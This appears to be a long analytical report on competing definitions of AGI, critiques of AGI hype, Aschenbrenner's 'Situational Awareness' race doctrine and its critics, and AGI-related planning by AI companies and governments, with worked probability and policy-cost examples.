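Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces their argument to functionalism, the view that a mind is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. Someone who rejects functionalism can accept every test result and still deny that the machine is intelligent. A sceptic might add that engineers designed language models to predict text, whereas people are the original example of intelligence.

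Another objection doesn't depend on philosophy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions, points out that the systems tested in 2025 fail the "well-educated adult" standard because it requires them to match such a person in every ability. It also points out that the standard doesn't specify whether good answers to prompts are enough.

OpenAI revived the dispute when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the company declared the AGI era based on the model's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to call the model AGI, although OpenAI's launch page quotes the foundation's Greg Kamradt calling it the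 best model they had ever tested.

This is consistent with a remark by François Chollet, who created the first ARC-AGI test, quoted by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. He said AGI will have arrived when nobody can create a test that is easy for people and impossible for AI. A perfect score on one test doesn't meet this standard if somebody can write another such test. Nor does it meet the standard in OpenAI's charter, since working out the rules of unfamiliar games is not most economically valuable work.

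| What counts as AGI | Had it arrived by November 2026? |
|---|---|
| Core mental abilities comparable to an individual person's (Chen and colleagues) | Yes, by February at the latest |
| All ten abilities of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not in the 2025 tests, where GPT-5 scored 57% |
| Nobody can write a test that is easy for people and impossible for AI (Chollet) | ARC Prize does not claim so |
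| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy (OpenAI's charter) | Unproven, since agents completed only 46% of OpenAI's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October |
| At least $100 billion in profits (OpenAI and Microsoft) | No |

### Plans that leave the word out

If Chen and colleagues are right, AGI has already arrived without noticeably affecting the finance ministry's revenue. A plan that takes effect "when AGI arrives" would then already be in effect or never take effect, depending on who reads it. The ministry can avoid this ambiguity by naming the event that matters for each decision, as it did with wages' share of national income.

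Other institutions could do the same. A health ministry might order emergency security checks once a publicly available model can break into a test copy of a typical hospital network without expert help. A research council might reconsider how it awards grants once agents can complete half of a set of month-long projects, as judged by reviewers who don't know who did the work. AI systems could reach either threshold before AGI arrives, after it arrives, or even if it never does.

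Naming a capability reduces arguments but doesn't end them, as METR's disagreement with Anthropic over its warning threshold showed. Specific triggers can also miss a danger that nobody thought to list, so an institution that uses them should still review its whole plan regularly. A vague word like AGI can help in that review by reminding people to consider abilities they have not named.

### What companies gain from talk of AGI

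Some critics object to what the idea of AGI does for the people promoting it, and a clear definition would not satisfy them. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender call AGI a convenient way for technology executives to avoid accountability while they collect billions in private investment and public spending. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) opens with the January 2025 announcement of Stargate, a project to build data centres for OpenAI. The investor Masayoshi Son, standing near President Trump, said AGI was coming "very, very soon".

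The AI Now Institute thinks such promises sustain investment in computing infrastructure, which only a few companies can afford to build. It compares them with the Strategic Computing Initiative, through which the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars on ambitious military AI in the 1980s, partly out of fear of Japan. The programme did not meet its own goals. This shows that governments do fund promises about AI that don't come true, but it is weak evidence about whether the present ones will.

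In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), the digital humanities scholar James O'Sullivan argues that the usual forecast also has a convenient length. He observes that since the middle of the 20th century, people have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades, which is soon enough to justify investment today but too far away for anyone to hold the forecaster to account. If the promises fail, he adds, the public may have to pay for part of the unused infrastructure.

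This argument has weakened as forecast timelines have shortened. Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have both given dates before 2030, so both men will probably still be in their jobs when people can check their claims.

Critics also think companies use the promise of AGI to excuse disappointing products. The AI Now Institute argues that companies can dismiss the persistent faults of language models by claiming that AGI will be a new kind of system without them. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who has defended the energy use of data centres on the grounds that AGI has the best chance of solving climate change. Schmidt's argument is bad regardless of when AGI arrives, because nobody has shown how a system would overcome the political obstacles to cutting emissions. But the critics' complaint is less convincing than it used to be as evidence that AI itself is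 weak. The fast-growing revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that customers are paying for what current systems can do, although it does not show that either company is profitable.

The complaint about regulation is more serious. O'Sullivan argues that executives who warn of catastrophe present themselves as reluctant guardians whom governments cannot do without. The ITWeb piece warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry influences its own regulators. A company may be able to do this without writing the rules, by influencing which risks officials worry about and whose expertise they trust.

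Governments do depend on AI companies for much of what they know about AI, and the redactions in METR's study of Anthropic show how little outsiders can check. This is another reason for governments to employ their own experts.

But people use AGI to argue both for and against regulation. Hanna and Bender say it helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House passed in 2025 and the Senate later rejected. O'Sullivan complains that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI imposed its strongest duties on the developers of the largest models, who had to share technical information with the government. That requirement counts against the claim that the idea of AGI protects these developers from scrutiny.

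### AGI and the dismantling of agencies

The political scientist Henry Farrell worries less about companies than about what officials may do if they believe those companies. His *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?*, from March 2025, describes a conversation with someone close to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's project to shrink the federal government. When Farrell suggested that destroying the government's ability to make decisions would harm America, the person replied, in his paraphrase, "so what? We'll have AGI by late 2026."

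Farrell thinks this follows naturally from preparing for AGI. If a data centre will soon hold the equivalent of a country full of geniuses, there seems little reason to keep the National Science Foundation and other research funding agencies. On this view, DOGE was only a beginning, because most human institutions are about to become obsolete.

Expecting AGI justifies dismissing scientific experts only if the plan considers no other outcome. Someone who gives AGI a one-in-three chance of arriving within ten years also leaves a two-in-three chance that it won't, in which case the country will need its scientists and the people who fund them. Even if AGI arrives on time, somebody has to decide which diseases to study and check whether the results are true. It is now late 2026, and an agency that dismissed its experts because AGI was forecast to arrive by now would still need them.

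Farrell's evidence that this reasoning influenced DOGE was fairly thin, mainly one conversation and reports that DOGE wanted to put government data into a large model. He and the statistician Cosma Shalizi later made a more careful claim in *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They say that speculation about AGI helped inspire the project but that many other causes overlapped with it, in a passage reproduced in Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*. Farrell adds that he would be startled to learn that Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, had been reading technological manifestos.

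He also explains why two groups that both want to use AI in government can have opposite aims. People who think like DOGE believe that officials should carry out the leader's wishes, and hope AI will do this without resisting. Other reformers want to give officials more freedom to respond to the public. A forecast of AGI can't settle which group is right. But his warning still applies to anyone who advises governments to take AGI seriously, because listeners may act on "AGI is coming" and ignore the probabilities attached to it.

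### How much a motive should count

An executive who profits from a claim may still be right, and drug companies profit from medicines that work. The motive affects how much his word is worth as evidence, which Bayes' theorem can show. Suppose, for illustration, that a planner gives AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2036 and then hears the head of an AI company say that it is coming. The executive would say this with 95% probability if AGI really were on its way and 80% if it weren't, because investors like to hear it. The planner's new estimate should be:

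(0.13 × 0.95) / (0.13 × 0.95 + 0.87 × 0.80) ≈ 15%

The statement raises the estimate only slightly. If it came instead from an expert with nothing to gain, who would say it with 80% probability if AGI were coming and 20% if it weren't, the estimate would rise to about 37%. So the right response to a self-interested forecast is mostly to ignore it and look for other evidence. Treating it as evidence against AGI coming would be a mistake, since in this example it still raises the estimate.

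Many people who don't sell AGI also take it seriously. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Superforecasters gain nothing from predicting an early date. Their median forecast and that of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed both fall in the 2040s, much later than the executives' dates, as one would expect if commercial interest made forecasts earlier. But the executives were only slightly too optimistic about recent progress, while most of the disinterested forecasters were too pessimistic.

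O'Sullivan would reply that even academics have something to gain. He describes how philanthropists in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good through careful calculation, paid for research on AI risk and helped place people in government. Young researchers then went where the money and prestige were. This is a reasonable explanation of why the subject grew, but critics of AGI also sell books and win grants, so dismissing everyone with a career interest would mean dismissing the critics too.

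The September 2026 calls for a slower pace are harder to interpret. On September 12, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which asked for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

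If executives talked about AGI only to attract money, it would be odd for them to ask for slower growth. But a coordinated slowdown could protect the leading companies from competitors, and asking for one fits O'Sullivan's picture of the reluctant guardian. His theory can explain both executives who race ahead and those who ask everyone to slow down, which makes it hard to refute. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find the same fault in vague claims about AGI. Giving up revenue by delaying a finished model is much better evidence of a company's sincerity than an essay is.

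### Whether AGI talk distracts from present harms

O'Sullivan's most important accusation is that fear of future machines makes people neglect those whom AI is hurting now. He describes warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm directs, and content moderators traumatized by viewing violence and child abuse. In his account, people barely notice this suffering when they talk about extinction.

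This is partly a claim about psychology, and the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then rated how much various risks concerned them.

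The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is evidence against the idea that worry is a fixed quantity, so that more of one kind means less of another. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risks.

The experiments measured what people said after reading a few headlines, which may differ from the effect of years of news coverage. They also can't show how governments divide their time and money. On that question, O'Sullivan's best example is Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, now part of the AI Security Institute, whose work centres on extreme risks. His other examples are weaker, because Biden's order also addressed civil rights, labour and discrimination, and the EU's AI Act covers present uses as well as general-purpose models.

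To show that AGI displaced more urgent work, a critic would need to find, for example, a bill on workplace surveillance that failed because legislators spent their time on superintelligence. O'Sullivan does not offer such a case, though one may exist. A labour ministry can check its own record more easily. If it has moved the inspectors who investigate automated management into a new AGI unit, then AGI has displaced more urgent work there, whatever the public says in surveys.

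## The national-security doctrine called AGI Realism, and its critics

In *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay series published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the United States to merge its leading AI companies into a government-led project, spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and build superintelligence before China does. He forecasts that more computing power, better algorithms and added tools will produce AGI around 2027, and that AGI will then automate AI research, leading to superintelligence by 2030. Because he expects superintelligence to determine which countries have military power, he concludes that the American state has to take charge of it.

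Leopold Aschenbrenner sets out the doctrine's three tenets in the closing part of Situational Awareness. The first is that "superintelligence is a matter of national security", because he expects it to be the most powerful weapon people have ever built. The second is that "America must lead", which in his view rules out a pause and requires more American electricity, data centres that no Middle Eastern dictator controls, and much better protection against Chinese spies. The third, "We need to not screw it up", covers the risks of wars fought with new weapons and of AI that its makers cannot fully control.

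He credits the "doomers" with seeing early that AGI was coming, but thinks they ignore the threat from authoritarian governments. He accuses the accelerationists of denying AGI itself to deny its risks.

The broad form of AGI realism requires only a reasonable chance of AGI, whereas the doctrine requires every step in its argument to hold. Suppose, for illustration, that a planner gives AGI by 2030 a 50% chance. If it arrives, she gives rapid superintelligence a 60% chance. If that follows, she gives its first owner a 50% chance of gaining a decisive military lead, and then gives a 50% chance that rivals refuse or break any deal. The chance of all four is 7.5%. Aschenbrenner could reply that avoiding a 7.5% chance of Chinese domination is worth a great deal. But an arms race also does harm in the other 92.5% of cases, so the planner has to count that harm too.

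### From trend lines to AGI by 2027

Aschenbrenner counts progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), an announcement of his seminar, puts growth in computing power at about half an order of magnitude a year and gains from better algorithms at about the same. Together they increase "effective compute" about tenfold a year. He adds gains from what he calls "unhobbling", such as letting a model reason step by step, use tools or work as an agent.

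By his account, the growth in effective compute between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 took AI from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He expected another increase of about the same size, roughly 100,000-fold, to produce AGI, by which he means systems that could do the whole job of an AI researcher. At a tenfold increase per year, that would take five years from GPT-4's release, until early 2028. *Retrospective Book Review* (2025), written a year after the essays appeared, estimates that the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was only about 21,000-fold. At the same rate, another increase of that size would be complete by mid-2027.

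This arithmetic shows when the computing power might arrive, but not what AI will be able to do with it. The Lawfare article *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) identifies four "leaps of faith" in the forecast: that GPT-4 was as smart as a bright high-school student, that models can reason, that companies will not run short of good training data, and that researchers will stop models from making things up.

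His evidence on reasoning is now out of date. He cited a best score of 43% on the ARC puzzles, compared with a human average of 84%, but newer models solve nearly all of them. He also doubted that unhobbling would help much, because a model with tools still has to know when and how to use them. Training models to reason step by step and use tools has since produced much of the progress, as Aschenbrenner predicted.

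Kannegieter's concern about reliability has held up better. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of getting ten steps right, if its errors are independent and it doesn't correct them. He also observed that much of what experts know is never written down, so models can't learn it from the internet. That may help explain why AI still has trouble designing useful experiments.

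Even a ten-year delay in AGI's arrival would change which policies make sense. Kannegieter argues that officials who expect a decisive contest within three years could justify almost anything, including nationalising laboratories and excluding foreign researchers. Such measures could slow the research and international cooperation that would make AI safer. He compares the danger to the red scares and the domino theory that helped take America into Vietnam. His objection applies to any plan that considers only AGI by 2027, whether or not his doubts about the technology are right.

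### From AGI to superintelligence

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner estimates that by 2027 companies could run enough automated researchers to match about 100 million people, and that these would soon work at ten or more times human speed. A leading laboratory had a few hundred human researchers in 2024, so he reckons that research effort would increase about a millionfold. He assumes that this would speed up progress in algorithms only tenfold, from half an order of magnitude a year to five orders of magnitude. One year would then bring about as much progress as there was between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

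He thinks the most serious obstacle is computing power for experiments, since the automated researchers would have no more of it than people do. But he expects them to use it at least ten times as efficiently, by testing ideas on small models, predicting results and finding bugs before an experiment starts. He asked colleagues at AI laboratories, who agreed that avoiding bugs and low-value experiments could cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. He concedes that the last tenth of a researcher's job might be hard to automate, but he expects this to add only a couple of years.

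His estimate depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. If research effort substitutes for computing power as poorly as AI coding did for human effort in the earlier formula, a million times more research effort would achieve little.

Aschenbrenner reports a good objection from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to progress at the leading laboratories if extra effort matters so much. METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic has doubled suggests that AI can speed up research, but a doubling is far below the tenfold increase Aschenbrenner expected by 2028.

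### Whether a lead would be decisive

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how decisive a technological lead can be. According to *The Free World Must Prevail*, another of his chapters, the American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology. Since he expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, he thinks a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

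Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons that could destroy American cities. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome even this deterrent. Better sensors might find submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones might sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. His doctrine depends heavily on this claim, because an American lead would not give "complete dominance" over a country that could still retaliate.

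*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such attacks even if a superintelligence planned them. Others cited in the paper expect spies to erase any lead. A country would also have to build and deploy the drones and interceptors, which takes time even after a machine has designed them. But Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a disarming strike could make governments quicker to fire in a crisis, even if no such strike were possible.

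### Why the state would take charge

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take over the development of AGI by 2027 or 2028, though not necessarily through literal nationalisation. He imagines a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials.

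Aschenbrenner thinks startups cannot protect their models from Chinese intelligence, and that no chief executive should control a weapon capable of overthrowing the government. He also expects competition to stop private companies from slowing down when their models start to look dangerous. These are good reasons for public control of superintelligence, but they would also support strict regulation of private companies. He rejects regulation because he expects the situation to change every week during an intelligence explosion, too fast for rules to keep up.

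Katzke and Futerman (2024) respond in *The Manhattan Trap* that government control would only move the problem, because whoever ran the project would have overwhelming power inside the United States and could stage a coup. Aschenbrenner relies on the courts, the constitution, and generals who refuse illegal orders to prevent this. But he warns that a robot army would make a Chinese dictator impossible to overthrow, because the machines would always obey. An American robot army would create the same danger unless its designers made it refuse illegal orders.

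Aschenbrenner says he is mainly predicting the project, not recommending it. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critical essay, calls his account "performative", because describing a race as unavoidable makes one more likely. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The idea had quickly reached official policy advice, though Aschenbrenner may not have caused the recommendation. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University, also calls on the "Free World" to win the race.

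### Whether racing creates the danger it is meant to prevent

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that governments know it, but they argue that a race would then be extremely dangerous. If China believed that an American project would make its nuclear weapons useless, it would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. If American security were too weak to prevent spying, China could copy the project and erase the American lead.

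They see three ways to avoid the risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing. America might keep the project secret, but the data centres, power and staff would be hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it thought it could win, but this requires a close race, which would leave America no time for safety.

A government might still choose to race. In the paper's example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20% chance of China building it, which the United States considers just as bad. Racing looks safer on those figures. But if racing also carries a separate risk of more than about 11% of an equally disastrous war, its combined risk exceeds 20%, and holding back becomes the better choice.

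Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which both countries would prefer to hold back but each will race if it expects the other to. They give each country 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets nothing. Let q be the chance that the rival holds back, and W the value of racing alone. A country should hold back when:

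10q > Wq + (1 − q), or q > 1 / (11 − W)

| Value of racing alone (W) | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 (Katzke and Futerman) | 11% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 50% |
| Above 10 | No amount is enough |

The higher values in this table are illustrative. They show that the disagreement is largely about what winning would be worth. Katzke and Futerman think even the winner risks war, loss of control and the end of its democracy, so they set W low. Aschenbrenner thinks an American victory would protect democracy and let America enforce safety rules worldwide, so his W would be much higher. If W were above 10, the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma, and trust would not help.

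He also thinks rivals are very unlikely to hold back and calls hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". Cold War treaties left each superpower with thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that cheats could win everything. Katzke and Futerman reply that inspectors could verify a ban because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That seems optimistic, since companies use similar chips and data centres for their most advanced models and for ordinary products. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

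Aschenbrenner would make a deal with China, but only once it was clear that America would win. America would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for safety rules and limits on the technology's spread. Katzke and Futerman's reasoning implies that China would have the most reason to attack at that point, and Aschenbrenner himself worries about last-minute sabotage. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race. *AI 2040: Plan A* also forecasts early AGI but proposes delaying it.

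### Whether leading makes AGI safer

Aschenbrenner's strongest argument for a lead is that it gives the leader time to pause. He thinks America may have to delay for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that its systems are safe. With a two-year lead it could do this and still be ahead, but if the lead were only two months, it would probably keep going.

This is true of a lead that America already has, but to gain one it may have to move faster and spend less on safety, and China may respond by doing the same. The leader also has to be willing to give up part of its advantage, and officials who believe that a few months could decide a war will find it hard to stop for six months.

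The book review makes the simpler objection that it hardly matters which country builds the AI first if nobody can control it. Aschenbrenner would use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. The review compares this to a game of telephone, because a small error could grow as it passes from one generation to the next.

### Deterrence as an alternative

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept that superintelligence could be decisive but reject a race to control it. They propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, by attacking its data centres. The threat of sabotage should deter governments from trying.

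Katzke and Futerman describe the danger of a rival attacking the leader's project. Under deterrence, the threat of such an attack is meant to keep the peace, so each country's projects must stay vulnerable. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wants to make American data centres as hard to attack as possible.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's programme, and find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think it might take that risk if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way. But rivals might not be able to tell whether one was, and a mistake could start a war. Even METR and Anthropic disagreed about a warning threshold, and a foreign intelligence agency would have much less information than they did.

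### The author's investment fund

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says it was for asking outside experts for feedback on a safety document, which the company considered a leak. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays. A course page from Aalborg University puts the fund at more than $1.5 billion.

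Kannegieter is right that this gives Aschenbrenner a reason to exaggerate. Alarming essays attract investors, and a government that spent trillions on chips and power would enrich the companies that supply them. But the fund is also some evidence that he believes his forecast. He made a large leveraged bet on the chip company Nvidia in early 2023, before he wrote the essays.

The fund's returns can't show whether the whole doctrine is correct. Nvidia can make large profits from data centres even if AGI never comes, and investors who overpay for shares can lose money even as AGI approaches. A rising share price also doesn't show that superintelligence would defeat a nuclear power or that China would break a treaty.

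### How his predictions had fared by 2026

Several people have checked the essays against later events. In a June 2025 audit, Nathan Delisle examined growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms separately. Jamie Harris evaluated a wider range of the predictions in March 2026.

| Prediction | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | Roughly right in the 2025 audit, though individual models were up to about three times above or below the trend |
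| AI outpaces many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | Right for exams, less clear for whole jobs |
| AI brings in more than $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic together passed this annualised rate in July 2026 |
| Openly released models lag a couple of years behind | Wrong, since the gap was only months |
| AI can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Undecided |
| The US government has an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Not yet due, and there was none by mid-2026 |

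Aschenbrenner was most clearly right about investment, which grew faster than he expected. His revenue forecast looked too high in March 2026, when Harris put the most generous estimate at about $60 billion, but revenue then rose quickly. Harris also found that models had met the benchmarks without producing the shock Aschenbrenner predicted.

The book review discusses whether AGI arriving mainly through unhobbling would vindicate him. That outcome would support his predicted date, and his forecast did include unhobbling. But it would be weaker evidence for his method of predicting AI's abilities from growth in effective compute.

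His worst prediction was about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He thought they were overrated, because the best models would need secret algorithms and data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars. He expected open models to remain useful but to lag "a couple years behind". By mid-2026, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 was only about three to six months behind the best proprietary models and cost much less to use.

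Aschenbrenner was right that the best models would stay proprietary. Some people accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If the accusation is true, it would help explain how the companies caught up, but also mean that rivals can copy much of a lead without stealing the model.

The size of the gap matters because his safety plan needs a lead of about two years. If AI research became ten times as fast, a six-month lead could equal five years of progress at the old rate and might become decisive. Until then, the six-month safety delay he thinks America may need would use up its entire lead.

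## How governments and companies have planned for AGI

Governments have done much less than Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted. Since 2025, they and the AI companies have mostly produced scenarios, lists of possible policies and new committees. Some have also hired people, committed money or set deadlines, and these decisions are better evidence of how seriously an institution takes AGI than speeches are. An institution can monitor AGI, prepare for it as a contingency, plan mainly for it or plan only for it. Several institutions talk as though they were planning mainly for AGI but do little more than monitor it.

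### Google DeepMind's economic policies

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a paper arguing that developers could not delay working out how to control AGI, according to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025). In January 2026 the company advertised for a Chief AGI Economist. Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026) reports that the economist would simulate economies after AGI and question existing assumptions about scarcity and wealth. A company that thought AGI was remote would have little reason to create this job, although a small research team costs a large laboratory very little.

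Alex Imas now directs the company's work on AGI economics. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies for an economy that AI has disrupted. They consider how much control each policy gives people over their lives and their government, how well it protects their welfare, whether a government could carry it out, and whether it would still work if AI's effects turned out differently.

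*Economic Policy for AGI*, a research paper, covers 24 measures and scenarios ranging from a mild one, in which some workers need time to find new jobs, to an extreme one, in which the economy no longer needs human labour. It recommends a "least regret" strategy, built around a negative income tax, that governments would introduce in phases.

Under a negative income tax, the government guarantees everyone a basic amount G and withdraws it at a rate t as their earnings Y rise:

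Payment = G − tY

Suppose G is 12,000 a year and t is 40%. Someone with no earnings receives 12,000, someone who earns 15,000 receives 6,000, and the payment stops once earnings reach 30,000. If AI cuts a person's wages, the payment rises automatically, and nobody has to prove that AI was responsible. The table shows what this would cost in a country with ten million workers, assuming that everyone not counted in a row earns more than 30,000.

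| What AI does to work | People who receive payments | Their average earnings | Average payment | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight disruption | 1 million | 20,000 | 4,000 | 4 billion |
| Severe disruption | 3 million | 15,000 | 6,000 | 18 billion |
| No paid work remains | 10 million | 0 | 12,000 | 120 billion |

The same negative income tax law would work in all three cases, which explains its appeal to people who don't know which one to expect. But the cost rises thirtyfold, and a government that taxes mainly wages couldn't pay for the last row.

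Several software agents evaluated the policies automatically. This method makes it easy to compare many combinations of policies, but it can't show how people would behave. In American experiments between 1968 and 1982, people who received a negative income tax worked somewhat less. That would be a serious problem in an economy short of workers, but it would hardly matter if the economy no longer needed them.

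In a later paper, Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg look for early signs of a transformation. They distinguish an AI agent's competence at particular skills from its ability to coordinate with other agents. A firm usually stops growing when organising more work internally costs more than buying it from outside. If agents coordinated cheaply, that limit could disappear, and firms could become far larger than any today. Most benchmarks don't measure coordination, so a planner who relies on them alone could miss the change. They also predict that AI will affect wages before it affects employment, which supports the finance ministry's choice of wages as its signpost.

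These proposals don't commit Google to anything. The DeepMind Institute, which published the essay, describes its pieces as conversation starters and not as Google's official view. Google DeepMind has prepared for AGI as a contingency in its research, but a government would have to pass the policies the essay proposes.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

On April 6, 2026, OpenAI published a 13-page paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age." The announcement, which has the same title, assumes that the world is moving toward superintelligence and argues that small policy changes won't be enough.

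OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* suggests that governments consider shifting taxes toward capital and profits from AI, creating a public fund that gives every citizen a share of AI-driven growth, and separating health insurance and pensions from jobs. It also proposes plans for containing dangerous models, a system for reporting accidents and near misses, and audits for a small number of highly capable models.

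OpenAI suggests an idea that works much like a signpost, in which cash payments, training and wage insurance would expand automatically once disruption from AI passes a defined threshold. Legislators could then debate the rules before a crisis instead of during one. But the list doesn't include a figure for the threshold or say how to measure disruption. If Imas is right that wages will change first, a threshold based on unemployment would release the money too late.

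OpenAI's own commitments are small. It offered research grants of up to $100,000, up to $1 million in credits for its models, and discussions at a new workshop in Washington. By June 9 it had received more than 400 responses to the paper and was reviewing possible grant recipients.

Critics quoted in Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) doubted OpenAI's motives and saw its proposals as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, calls the paper marketing and notes that OpenAI faced growing competition and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The proposals aren't purely self-serving, since higher taxes on AI profits would cost OpenAI money, but supporting a particular bill would be better evidence of its sincerity than endorsing a general idea.

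Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) covers several possible futures, including one in which AI becomes a general substitute for human labour and produces growth on a scale the modern world has never seen. In that case, Anthropic thinks the main problem would be sharing the gains. Anthropic had earlier collected ideas from economists and policy experts, grouped them into nine categories, including worker training, faster building permits, tax policy and social services, and matched them to different economic scenarios.

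Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* commits a further $350 million, of which $200 million will pay for large trials of promising policies and evaluations of existing programmes. Trials could improve estimates of the share of the loss that a policy would avert, one of the least certain numbers in the earlier rule for when to prepare. But a trial in 2027 can only show how a policy works in an economy where most people can still find jobs.

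### Scenarios and crisis games

Canada produced one of the most systematic sets of scenarios. On March 26, 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held a workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the results.

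They build five scenarios for 2030 by varying how capable AI becomes, how well people can control it, and how many developers are close to the lead.

| Scenario | State of AI | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than today | Misuse | Promote adoption, strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, but short of AGI | People gradually lose influence | Manage disruption, coordinate regulation |
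| Hypercompetition | Several controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast war | Cooperate to prevent conflict |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that it serves everyone |
| Rogue ASI | Uncontrollable superintelligence | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building it |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat AGI as a contingency. They argue that, given the rate of progress, the investment and the views of credible scientists, governments would be imprudent not to prepare for AGI or superintelligence arriving within five years. They don't claim that superintelligence by 2030 is likely.

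However, none of the scenarios covers AGI that stays at roughly human level and spreads slowly, which a finance ministry might consider the most likely way for AGI to arrive. The set goes directly from AI that falls short of AGI to superintelligence. The scenarios were chosen to reveal neglected security risks, which is reasonable for intelligence officials, but other departments would need to supplement them.

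In 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates up to 2030. Officials who use them have to consider slower and steady progress as well as the two extremes.

Scenarios can also help with budgets. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) studied how combinations of faster productivity growth, greater inequality, lost jobs and a larger share of income for owners of capital would affect American government debt. They concluded that policies that work across several scenarios would be especially valuable. A standard formula shows why the direction of the effect on debt is hard to guess:

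Next year's debt ratio = d(1 + i)/(1 + g) + b

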